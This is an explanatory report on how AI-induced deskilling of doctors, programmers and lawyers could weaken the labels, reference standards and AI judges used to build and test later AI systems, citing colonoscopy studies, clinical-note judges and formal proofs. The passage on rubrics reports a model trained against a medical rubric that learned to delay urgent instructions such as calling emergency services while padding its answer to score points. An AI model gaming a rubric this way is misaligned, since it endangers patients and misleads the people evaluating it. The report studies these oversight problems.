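# When professionals deskilled by AI label and validate later AI systems

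## How professional judgments become training data and test standards

Professionals who use AI also help build it. Doctors label the images that a diagnostic model learns from, and developers score the model against the same kind of labels. Once a product is in use, doctors, programmers and lawyers report its mistakes and approve its output, and developers can use that feedback in the next version. This process relies on professionals being able to judge the task independently of the AI. Daily work with AI may weaken that ability. If it does, errors that professionals no longer notice could become part of the standard for judging the next system.

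Most of the evidence comes from medicine. For example, several groups have published how they turned colonoscopy images into data.

### From a polyp to a label

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for polyps, growths on the lining that can turn into cancer. She removes the ones she finds, and a pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope. AI products now analyse the camera's video as she works. One of them, GI Genius, superimposes a green box on the video when it detects a lesion, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's *De Novo Summary (DEN200055/S001)*.

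A model needs images in which somebody has already drawn a box around the polyp to learn where the box belongs. *REAL-Colon* (Biffi, Antonelli and colleagues, 2024) describes how people drew these boxes for sixty complete procedures. Ten annotation specialists, supervised by gastroenterologists, started from the moment the endoscopist had fully removed a polyp and worked backwards frame by frame, boxing the polyp until they reached its first appearance. They refined the boxes in weekly meetings with the doctors and checked each polyp against the patient's record. They produced 351,264 boxes around 132 removed polyps, in 2.7 million frames.

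Each box is a *label*, the answer attached to a case. Developers use labels to train a model or to score it. A *labeler* is a professional who supplies labels, either as a separate task or through ordinary work, as the endoscopist does when she decides what to cut out. The doctor often does not draw the box herself. For *PolypDB* (2024), another set of colonoscopy images, a research associate made the markings and at least two senior gastroenterologists checked each one. Six senior gastroenterologists verified the 3,762 labels in *A multi-centre polyp detection and segmentation dataset for generalisability assessment* (2021). Checking someone else's mark is a different task from finding the polyp, and it is probably easier to do inattentively.

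Because the annotation in Biffi and colleagues' dataset works backwards from each removal, pathology could reveal the endoscopists' false alarms but not the polyps they missed. Under the microscope, 19 of the 132 growths in the dataset turned out to be ulcers, lipomas, lymphoid tissue or healthy lining rather than polyps. A polyp that stayed in the patient has no removal to start from and no tissue to examine, so unless an annotator happens to spot it, its frames enter the dataset as frames without a polyp.

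### How labels score a model

Biffi and colleagues trained a detection model on forty of their videos, tuned it on eight and tested it on twelve. The same people had labelled all sixty using the same protocol. GI Genius has a similar history. Innolitics, which publishes summaries of FDA device files, reports that videos from a single clinical study were used for both training and the standalone test. It also reports that, for the test, endoscopists drew boxes around polyps confirmed by pathology, and testers measured how much the device's markers overlapped the boxes.

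The *reference standard* is the answer that testers treat as correct. *Artificial intelligence in neuroradiology* lists its usual sources as an expert's direct observation of the image or the patient, pathology, and occasionally the patient's later course. Tests of a single product can use several of these. For a colonoscopy system called CADDIE, Innolitics lists pathology as the standard for polyps, but what trained annotators saw in each frame as the standard for recognising the cecum, the pouch where the large bowel begins. A decline in the labelers' skill would therefore threaten the cecum test much more directly than the polyp test.

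Two percentages summarise most such tests. *Sensitivity* is the share of cases with the condition that a reader or model finds, and *specificity* is the share of cases without it that the reader or model correctly clears. Take an invented test of 1,000 frames:

| | Polyp, by the reference standard | No polyp, by the reference standard |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the frame | 50 | 45 |
| Model does not flag it | 50 | 855 |
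| Total | 100 | 900 |

Sensitivity is 50 out of 100, or 50%, and specificity is 855 out of 900, or 95%. These numbers are close to those of a real model. The best model that Biffi and colleagues trained flagged 50.5% of frames with a polyp and raised a false alarm on 5.4% of the rest, though they used an off-the-shelf detector to check that their data were usable, not to build a competitive product.

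The column headings refer to the reference standard, which may differ from the truth. If the labelers overlooked a polyp, its frames are in the right-hand column. The score then counts a model's detections of that polyp as false alarms and its misses as correct results. The score cannot reveal a *shared error*, a mistake that the model and the labeler both make on the same case.

Labelling continues in a looser form after release. An endoscopist who tells the manufacturer that the green box keeps landing on bubbles has filed an *error report*. One who accepts the system's finding into the patient's record has given a *sign-off*, a professional's formal approval of an AI output or of a system's release. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before acting on them. Developers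 can turn both error reports and sign-offs into new labels. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this feedback loop for AI agents whose tired overseers approve too quickly. Labels made this way are nearly always *assisted labels*, meaning that the person who gave them had already seen the AI's output on the case.

### Where the concern comes from

The underlying idea dates back at least to 1983. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes process plants and flight decks where designers automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the same operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Skills fade without use, and monitoring gives no practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one by the time an emergency comes. Bainbridge also reported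 a concern that the automated systems of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. She asked who would notice if the alarm itself stopped working properly. She thought that making the operator keep a log would not help, because people can write down numbers without taking in what they are.

She wrote about the operator's ability to monitor a plant and rescue it. With machine learning, developers can also use the monitor's judgments to build the next machine. In *Artificial intelligence and deskilling in medicine*, Monteith, Glenn and colleagues (2026) predict that many clinical staff will in time have no experience with the skills used to train the automation. A hospital in that position would have trouble finding anyone to redo the labels. But the prediction is one sentence in a feature article without new data,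 and they acknowledge disagreement about how much reliance on technology contributes to the loss of skill.

*The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 World Economic Forum article that gives its author's views and not the Forum's, brought a version of the argument to policymakers. It argues that people stay competent to oversee an AI system by practising the task themselves, and they lose that practice when the system takes over, so a better system can end up with weaker supervision. A law can guarantee that somebody is able to intervene, but not that this person can still tell when to do so. The article documents how fast AI scores have risen on expert-level tests but includes no measurements of any overseer's skill over time.

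*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) contains the scenario closest to the full concern. Jan Beger retells it in *The Question Your Validation Can't Answer*. Junior radiologists learn from AI-annotated cases, while their seniors lose unassisted skill and catch fewer of the errors that the AI also misses. Both groups confirm the AI's readings, and the AI learns from the confirmations. Beger, who works for GE HealthCare, notes that Trivedi and colleagues constructed the scenario and did not observe it in a radiology department.

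### The chain of four claims

*Unaided performance* is how well a person does a task with no AI output available. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill the person once had, here through routine use of AI. Natali (2025) describes its clinical form as a shift from diagnosing patients to validating what the AI recommends. With these terms, the concern comes to four claims:

1. Routine use of AI erodes professionals' unaided skill.
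2. The eroded skill produces errors that coincide with the model's errors.
3. Those errors enter the tests and the training data.
4. Nobody notices, because the people who check make the same errors.

Researchers have evidence on individual links, but no known study follows all four links in one setting. Each claim could be false even if the others are true.

There is some direct evidence that using AI erodes professionals' skills. Most prominently, experienced endoscopists in Poland found fewer precancerous growths when working without AI than they had before they began using it, as Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reported in June 2026. Such erosion need not happen everywhere, because labelling is itself a form of practice. *The impact of artificial intelligence on clinical education*, a study of trainee doctors' views in London, suggests that involving clinicians in labelling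 would help trainees keep developing their skills. This recommendation is reasonable, but the study did not measure the effect.

The claim that doctors' errors coincide with the model's is arguably the weakest of the four. Doctors who lose skill might become worse at random, or worse at precisely what the model does well, because they have stopped doing that part themselves. An endoscopist who leaves small polyps to the AI could start missing small polyps that the AI finds easily, and her faulty labels would then lower the model's score instead of raising it. For the errors to coincide, something has to lead doctors towards the model's own mistakes. Learning from AI-annotated cases could do that. Physicians may also keep applying an AI's biased recommendations when they later do the task alone, as Monteith and colleagues note, citing earlier work.

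Whether errors reach the tests depends on the reference standard. Pathology results keep some errors out, as do labels made before the AI was introduced. Without such safeguards, some evidence suggests that labelling errors affect later models. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) examined MedCalc-Bench, a medical test set, and found that labels written by a language model can bias the models trained against them without being noticed. Those errors came from a language model rather than a deskilled doctor, and the comparison used only 50 physician-labelled cases. According to the paper, physicians make calculation errors too.

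People would probably notice an error if a cancer appeared two years after a clear colonoscopy and someone connected the two. Comparison with an *unassisted reference group* (practitioners who work without AI, or a set share of cases handled without it) could also reveal errors. An *AI judge*, a model that grades another system's output against stated criteria, would help less if it had learned from the same labels. Ordinary management data would probably not help either. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026) argues that measures of output volume cannot detect a loss of expertise, and that people with senior titles may come to know less than their predecessors did. The second point is a problem for dataset builders, who tend to vouch for their labelers by seniority, because years of experience are weaker evidence of skill if an AI did part of the work. *PolypDB*, for instance, notes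 that most of its gastroenterologists had over ten years of experience in colonoscopy.

### Lost skill, swayed judgment and machine-written records

Discussions of this subject often confuse deskilling with other problems, including *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over other evidence, even when it is wrong. Automation bias can affect people whose skills are fully intact. The World Economic Forum article cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots followed faulty prompts or failed to act on problems the system had missed, with error rates of around 55%, even though they could have checked the information they needed. If the machine's suggestion is hidden, a skilled pilot should do well again, but a deskilled one will not. An organisation can therefore deal with automation bias by changing what labelers see, but to deal with deskilling it has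 to retrain them or find others.

AI-written text in medical records is a separate problem from deskilling, because it can affect later models even if no clinician's judgment has changed. By 2024, 31.5% of US hospitals had put generative AI into clinical use, according to *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers give the example of a patient with a subtle collapsed lung whose AI-assisted reports repeatedly state that there are no acute findings. The reports stay in the record, and a later model learns the omission as normal. When He and colleagues trained successive models on the output of earlier ones, rare findings disappeared from the generated reports. No clinician took part in that training loop, so the result isn't evidence about clinicians' skill.

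Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, warn of feedback loops both when annotators pass their work to an AI and when using AI influences the annotators. Both problems can affect the same label, and a developer may be unable to tell which occurred from the finished label alone.

### Code, contracts and accounts

Programmers now approve large amounts of code that AI agents have written. Drawing on earlier research, Mitchell and colleagues report that developers become "cognitively distant" from the code they review. Even experienced developers assume that an agent will follow its stated plan, and that code is correct if it passes its unit tests (small automated checks). Software has one advantage over colonoscopy because anyone can run the code to see whether it fails, although this reveals only the failures that someone thought to test for.

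Scientific American describes a 2018 study of accountants by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team. The accountants had used an automated system, which was not AI, for more than a decade. Once it was gone, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

The argument is still hypothetical for law. The World Economic Forum article describes an imagined lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts, and raises the question of when she loses her feel for a strategic omission. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) reports that leaders in the field worry that automating research, cite-checking and first drafts will remove the work junior lawyers used to learn from. Those lawyers would have failed to develop the skill rather than lost it, but labelers recruited from that generation would pose much the same problem. Like a missed polyp,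 an omitted clause leaves the labeler nothing to mark. The omission may come to light only in a dispute years later, if there ever is one, and until then the reference standard is the opinion of the lawyer who reviewed the draft.

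## Deciding which cases need an expert's label at all

Eroded skill can distort a test only when a professional's opinion is used as the correct answer. Some tasks have correct answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion, and a developer who identifies those tasks early can save scarce experts for the rest.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two medical models. The American College of Surgeons built a surgical risk calculator from the records of 1,414,006 patients at 393 hospitals. It uses 21 facts known before an operation to predict outcomes such as death and complications. The hospitals had recorded what happened to each patient, so the developers could check every prediction against the actual outcome. The other model reads photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage from diabetes to the blood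 vessels at the back of the eye. Its developers had no recorded outcome that could settle whether a photograph showed the disease, so they trained the model on 128,175 graded images and tested it against the majority decision of at least seven board-certified ophthalmologists.

If ophthalmologists gradually stopped noticing the faintest signs of retinopathy, the test for the retinal model would get worse because it relies on their labels, while the test for the calculator would not change. Having seven ophthalmologists vote on a label helps correct one reader's mistakes, but it would not recover a sign that most of the profession no longer sees.

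Besides experts, developers can get correct answers from mechanical checks and AI judges. A *mechanical check* is a fixed rule that a computer applies without interpretation, for example to see whether a dose adds up, a program passes its tests or each line of a proof follows from earlier ones. An AI judge interprets the material it assesses, usually using a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. Developers use AI judges mostly for free text, because a medical question, for example, can be answered correctly in many different ways.

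### The argument that experts' skill will matter little

Someone could accept that AI deskills professionals and still not worry about the tests of later AI systems. As developers move to testing with outcomes, mechanical checks and AI judges, fewer tests will depend on the judgment of a tired or out-of-practice expert.

Outcomes may be a better standard than experts' labels even when the experts are at their best. Ziad Obermeyer of the University of California, Berkeley, argued this at a meeting of imaging specialists, Allegretto (2023) reported in *SIIM*: "Machine learning should do better than humans, not just copy them." His example was knee pain, which differs between racial groups. Radiologists' severity grades for knee x-rays accounted for 9% of that disparity, while an algorithm that used patients' own reports of pain accounted for 43%. This suggests that the x-rays contained something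 relevant that the standard grades left out. A model trained to copy the radiologists would have left it out too, even though they had not lost any skill.

The best example of a mechanical check comes from mathematics. In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao said of training AI on long proofs, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) still described the correctness of research-level proofs as hard to establish without expert review. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). An unreleased model had produced them after OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes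 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, about 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The result of that check doesn't depend on whether the mathematicians who use Lean have kept up their own mathematical skills.

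AI judges can assess large volumes of text that no conventional program can check. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that one vendor's documentation system drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week. No hospital could pay clinicians to read all of those notes twice. In a favourable test, *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge and physicians separately classified 1,285 exchanges between surgical patients and an AI assistant at two Mayo Clinic sites, and agreed on 93.1%. *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI judges in healthcare, describes a judge that caught errors human reviewers had missed, including medications that did not belong in an answer about asthma.

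An AI judge also doesn't lose skill from lack of practice between cases. Its vendor can change the underlying model without changing the product's name, but a developer can guard against that by staying on one version and re-scoring a set of old cases.

This argument is right about much work, but it is weaker where the alternative sources still depend on experts in ways less visible than labeling.

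### What a proof checker leaves to people

A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts without Lean versions because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. It also revised fourteen more. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits experts with finding the error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays the company's account that an internal audit found it. Either way, a faithful Lean version would have exposed the mistake before publication.

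OpenAI had warned that unformalized results could contain errors. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version, which make up more than half of the total.

The share of manuscripts that are formally verified can also be lower in a particular specialty than the overall figure. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts connected to his field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

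Even a successful check certifies only the statement that someone put into Lean. OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, came with a Lean proof. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in Hindustan Times, reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that this proof does not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem by a different route, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The mismatch is therefore unlikely to invalidate the solution, but it took mathematicians to find it.

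The same difficulty could be worse with a mistranslated theorem. If a formal definition is slightly too narrow, the computer will correctly confirm a result other than the intended one.

Lean also can't check whether a result is new or important. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) describes a mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. When the article's writer asked ChatGPT about one of the high-profile results, it called the result a serious hallucination that needed a complete expert audit. ChatGPT may be wrong, so someone who understands the mathematics would have to decide whether the manuscript is correct.

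OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release. The group holds that machine-made arguments do not remove the need for human understanding and collective checking, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026). The Navier–Stokes case supports this view, which might otherwise be dismissed as a profession defending its work. Still, formalized mathematics does need less expert checking, because comparing a theorem's formal statement with its intended meaning takes much less labour than checking every line of a proof.

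### Outcomes that nobody looked for

A less obvious weakness of medical outcomes is that some are found only if someone looks for them. Hospitals usually find out whether a surgical patient had a complication within the follow-up period. With cancer, though, a lesion that neither the reader nor the model suspected may never be biopsied, like the polyps that endoscopists left in place.

Statisticians treat this as a problem of *label selection*, in which the correct answer is available for only some of the cases on which the model will run, and those cases are not typical. In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated the effects using artificial data on which a model had a true sensitivity of 75%. The same model's measured sensitivity fell to 63% when the available labels came mostly from hard cases and rose to 85% when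 they came mostly from easy ones.

Corbin and colleagues used Stanford hospital records to simulate models that warn doctors against ordering blood tests with predictable results. If a doctor follows the warning, the test never happens and nobody learns whether the prediction was right. The labelled cases are then the ones the model was unsure about. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen abnormal result above a randomly chosen normal one. The uncorrected estimate was up to 20% too low, which could lead a hospital to switch off a model that was working well.

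With cancer, the error will often make the model's sensitivity look higher than it is. Suppose 200 of 10,000 people scanned have a tumour. The reader, the model or both flag 1,000 people, including 160 with a tumour, and all 1,000 have a biopsy. The model flagged 140 of those 160 tumours, and the reader alone flagged the other 20. Measured against the biopsies, the model's sensitivity is 140 out of 160, or 87.5%. But another 40 people have tumours that neither flagged, so its true sensitivity is 140 out of 200, or 70%.

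Deskilling would make this worse. If the reader's skill declines and she catches only 10 of the tumours that the model misses, the biopsies confirm 150 tumours instead of 160. The model's measured sensitivity rises to 93%, although the model has not changed and patients are worse off.

The remedy is to verify a random sample of the cases nobody suspected. In this example, 9,000 people had no biopsy. If doctors could somehow determine which people in a random tenth of that group, 900 people, had tumours, they would expect to find four. Each of those four represents ten in the full group, so the estimated total rises from 160 tumours to 200, and the estimated sensitivity returns to 70%.

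In general, each verified case counts in proportion to how unlikely it was to be verified:

estimated score = Σ(mᵢ / pᵢ) ÷ Σ(1 / pᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the model's score on case i, for instance 1 for a tumour it found and 0 for one it missed, and pᵢ is the probability that someone verifies that case. For sensitivity, the sums include only verified cases with a tumour.

The sample has to be random. Otherwise pᵢ can only be guessed, because doctors decide whom to test partly from information they never record. Corbin and colleagues proposed that the computer withhold a small share of its warnings at random. If it withholds 5% of them, each blood test that goes ahead as a result counts twenty times. In their simulations this recovered the model's true performance, but they did not try it in a working hospital.

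Blood tests suit this approach because the doctor was about to order one anyway. No ethics committee would approve 900 biopsies on people with no suspicious finding, so random verification for cancer would have to use a less invasive check, such as a repeat scan, a careful second reading or several years of follow-up. A second reading again depends on expert skill, and follow-up misses tumours that never cause trouble.

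The estimate is also imprecise because the sample contains so few tumours. A random group of 900 could easily contain two tumours or six instead of the expected four, which would move the estimated sensitivity to 78% or 64%. A hospital would need a much larger sample, or several years of samples, to distinguish a good model from a mediocre one.

Waiting for outcome data has its own drawbacks. Obermeyer told the imaging meeting that acquiring data for one study of electrocardiograms had taken several years because of regulatory and data-extraction problems. A developer can store a model's predictions and score them once the outcomes arrive, but may have replaced the model by then. Treatment can also make the recorded outcome misleading. If a surgeon heeds a warning and prevents the complication, a correct prediction looks like a false alarm.

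A biopsy also depends partly on expertise, because a pathologist has to interpret it. It's a better standard than the endoscopist's or radiologist's impression mainly because the pathologist has better evidence and is a different person. If pathologists came to rely on AI as well, their readings would need the same scrutiny.

### How AI judges perform on the errors that matter

AI judges have trouble detecting missing information, and a human reader who has stopped paying attention is likely to overlook it too. For example, an AI scribe, which drafts clinical notes from a recorded consultation, might leave out an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns, and the note would still read well.

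Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested LLM judges on 500 pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one error. In 298 pairs, the flawed note omitted a fact established in the consultation transcript. In the other 202, it contained something added or altered. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note lower than the intact one, with 0.5 expected by chance. Eight judge designs achieved 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on missing facts.

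Those figures overstate what a hospital could expect, because it has no complete version of the note for comparison. When given one note at a time, none of the eight designs flagged incomplete notes reliably more often than perfect ones. Telling a judge to check completeness made little difference. Fox and colleagues suggest that an open question such as "is anything missing?" gives the model no text to examine.

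Splitting the question into steps gave better results. A model first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked the note for each one. This approach detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of intact notes. A single prompt containing the same steps detected 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. Both methods still missed well over half of the incomplete notes.

One reason for caution about these numbers is that the eight designs used one family of models, with extended reasoning turned off and answers kept short, to match common cost limits. A judge from another family did somewhat better on single notes, though it too found added content much more easily than missing content. Another reason is that Fox and colleagues run an AI judge commercially, although their own judge did poorly on omissions, at 0.518.

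Abou Mrad and colleagues also include a result from Gershon and colleagues' 2026 evaluation of a decision-support system for children's medicine. AI judges agreed with physicians when they rated safety on a graded scale, but when the prompt asked for pass or fail, they passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. The judges agreed with one another more than with the physicians, and panels of different models matched the physicians no better than the best single judge did.

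A judge's quality depends heavily on what it has to decide and the wording of the request. In an audit of three commercial scribes, Fox and colleagues found that a judge confirmed 9.3% of the suspected errors under one instruction and 79.0% under another, with everything else unchanged. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Abou Mrad and colleagues found that replacing an expert panel with a judge changed the preferred text in 41.7% of comparisons.

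High overall agreement doesn't rule out such failures. Abou Mrad and colleagues construct an example with 100 notes, five of them unsafe. A judge that misses all five and wrongly flags five safe notes still agrees with clinicians on 90% of the notes, even though its sensitivity to unsafe notes is zero.

A milder version of this appears in real data. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether chatbots give in to simulated emergency patients. Across 95 conversations, a panel of three AI judges matched two physicians almost perfectly on that question. But one physician classed 5.3% of the conversations as avoidance and the other classed 10.5%, while the panel never used that category. In the Mayo Clinic study, the judge had a specificity of 90.2%, so it accepted about one in ten of the responses that physicians considered wrong.

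To find out what a judge misses, researchers need a test set with enough failures, selected without the judge's help. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) reports that two sets of responses, selected with the help of the judge's own labels, contained too few that physicians considered unsafe. The researchers therefore added another 72 responses, which they chose without looking at the judge's verdicts. They had removed information from the cases that these responses addressed.

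Results also need to be reported separately for each criterion. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends this after reviewing earlier work, including a comparison of five judges in which even the best judge matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria.

Doctors can be unreliable reviewers. In a study of AI-drafted patient messages that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, though they did about as well on omissions as on other mistakes. Clinicians' own notes can be unreliable too. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes that researchers commonly use as reference answers, and found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every one. For facts spoken aloud, the transcript is a better reference standard than the doctor's note or memory.

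For judgments of safety or adequacy, researchers validate AI judges by comparing them with clinicians. If the clinicians had lost the skill to recognise an unsafe answer, a judge that passed the answer would appear more accurate than it is. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that four AI judges were all more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians on 50 responses. If that clinician's standards slipped, the measured gap would close even if the judges had not improved. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a review in which 13 of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges did not validate them with human experts at all.

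### What a rubric can contain

Ahmad Al-Dahle, the chief technology officer of Airbnb, thinks the limits of AI judges lie in their rubrics. In a May 2026 guest article for VentureBeat, he argues that a rubric can capture only what its author knew to measure, and that training hard against it produces a model that satisfies the rubric but is not necessarily right. He writes that experts also get a sense that something is off, which they cannot put into a rubric because they have to experience it first.

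Al-Dahle contrasts professional work with the game of Go. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned to play at a superhuman level without human examples because the rules of Go never change and every game ends in a clear win or loss. Laws and financial instruments change, and it may take years to find out whether a diagnosis was right. He therefore expects AI development to keep needing skilled human evaluators, while companies automate the junior work that used to train them.

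His article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how much a rubric leaves out. Some of what experts know is quite easy to write down. In the asthma example from *Artificial Authority*, researchers first gave the judge a basic prompt, then added examples marked up by experts, and finally added detailed guidelines. The judge's average error on a four-point scale (0 to 3) fell from 1.20 to 0.94 and then to 0.62. Fox and colleagues' list of facts also improved the instructions, recovering some omissions that a general request for completeness did not.

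The worry about training against a rubric has firmer support. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a study in which a model earned points for each item on a medical rubric. The model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and to make up the points with additional advice. Its answers became less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged on physicians' criteria that it had not trained on. The study did not measure harm to patients. A team can cause a similar drift without training by trying many prompts and keeping the one the judge scores highest.

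Someone has to notice when a rubric is missing a criterion. In the scribe example, a clinician who remembers patients returning too late with chest pain would probably want the rubric to cover follow-up instructions, but one who has only ever approved AI-drafted notes might not think of it. Deskilling could therefore make an AI judge worse through its rubric, even if clinicians label no cases. Nobody appears to have measured this, but it follows from how people write rubrics.

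Al-Dahle concedes that researchers may yet find a way to evaluate AI systems without human judgment, perhaps with better synthetic data or models that reliably correct themselves, but he says no such method exists today. OpenAI's formalized proofs come close in a field where correctness has an exact definition. For clinical text, Abou Mrad and colleagues found no prospective study that compared training labels from an AI judge with those from clinicians and scored both using independent clinical measures. Their article is a perspective, and 19 of its 66 references are preprints, so the evidence may change quickly.

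### Choosing a source for each task

Developers can decide most cases by asking whether the correct answer would come to light even if nobody suspected a problem, and whether someone can fully specify in advance what would count as correct. If both answers are no, the developer needs experts who can do the task unaided. The table applies these questions to common tasks.

| Task | Best source of the correct answer | What still requires an expert |
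|---|---|---|
| Predicting an event that hospitals record for every patient, such as death after surgery | The recorded outcome | Defining the event and spotting where treatment changed it |
| Finding a lesion that doctors confirm only after suspicion | Biopsy for suspected cases, plus follow-up or re-examination of a random sample of the others | Interpreting the biopsy and re-examining the sample |
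| Checking a dose calculation or the state of a record | A mechanical check | Writing the rule and its exceptions |
| Writing software | Automated tests | Deciding what the tests should cover and reviewing what they don't |
| Proving a theorem, with a formal version | A proof checker | Comparing the formal statement with the claim, and judging novelty and importance |
| Proving a theorem, without a formal version | Expert review until a formal version exists | Checking the whole argument |
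| Recording what a patient and doctor said | The transcript, with an AI judge checking one fact at a time | Deciding which facts matter and reviewing a random sample of notes that passed |
| Grading an image when no later event settles the answer | Several experts who read it independently and without AI | The entire judgment |
| Giving open-ended medical or legal advice | Expert judgment, with an AI judge for volume once it has passed a test on each criterion | Writing the rubric, supplying the comparison labels and reviewing a random sample of answers that passed |

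## Testing whether labelers can still do the task unaided

When no biopsy, recorded outcome or mechanical check can settle a case, a developer needs labelers who can still do the task without AI. The developer has to test whether they can, not just ask them. According to Scientific American, 77% of physicians in a US survey worry about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, but how much a physician worries may not match how much skill they have lost. Research on whether AI erodes skill suggests how large a loss the test might have to detect.

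### Endoscopists before and after AI

The most direct evidence of a loss comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 endoscopists who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. In late 2021, the centres began using an AI polyp detector in a trial that switched the AI on or off by date. The researchers could therefore compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its arrival and the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 procedures after the change so that the doctors had time to get used to the system.

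The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a polyp that can turn into cancer) or a cancer. It fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds ratio was 0.69, where 1 would mean no change.

A before-and-after comparison can't rule out that something else changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, when some were done with AI and some without. The later patients may have differed in ways nobody recorded, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

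The fall is harder to interpret because, even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of colonoscopies, less than they had found without it a few months earlier. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have started to search less carefully whether the AI was on or off.

The loss was larger among the five women endoscopists, who went from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the fourteen men, who went from 25.2% to 22.4%. The men's drop is small enough to be chance, and some of the women's may be regression to the mean, where unusually good results are followed by more ordinary ones. The rate of advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk of cancer, did not change (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after). If the loss is real, it probably concerns less conspicuous growths, which would be the first to go missing from a dataset that starts from the polyps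 doctors remove.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the AI system GI Genius. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced endoscopists, this rate was 28.3% before and 27.2% after, rising for three of them and falling for the other three. For the seven less experienced ones, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but that remaining gain almost disappears after allowing for which of them did most of the later procedures.

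The two studies, which share an author in Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo, conflict less than they seem to. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. Their measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed more often. The confidence intervals for the odds ratios overlap, running from 0.76 to 1.12 for the experienced Norwegians (odds ratio 0.93) and from 0.53 to 0.89 for the Polish doctors. Both results are compatible with a fall of about three percentage points, half of what the Polish figures suggest.

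If the effect does fade quickly, it may be closer to inattention than to lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers of mammograms found fewer cancers when they expected AI support, and another in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using AI. People tend to concentrate when they know they are being tested, so a labeler could pass a formal test and still produce poor labels during routine work.

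### The case that AI raises skill

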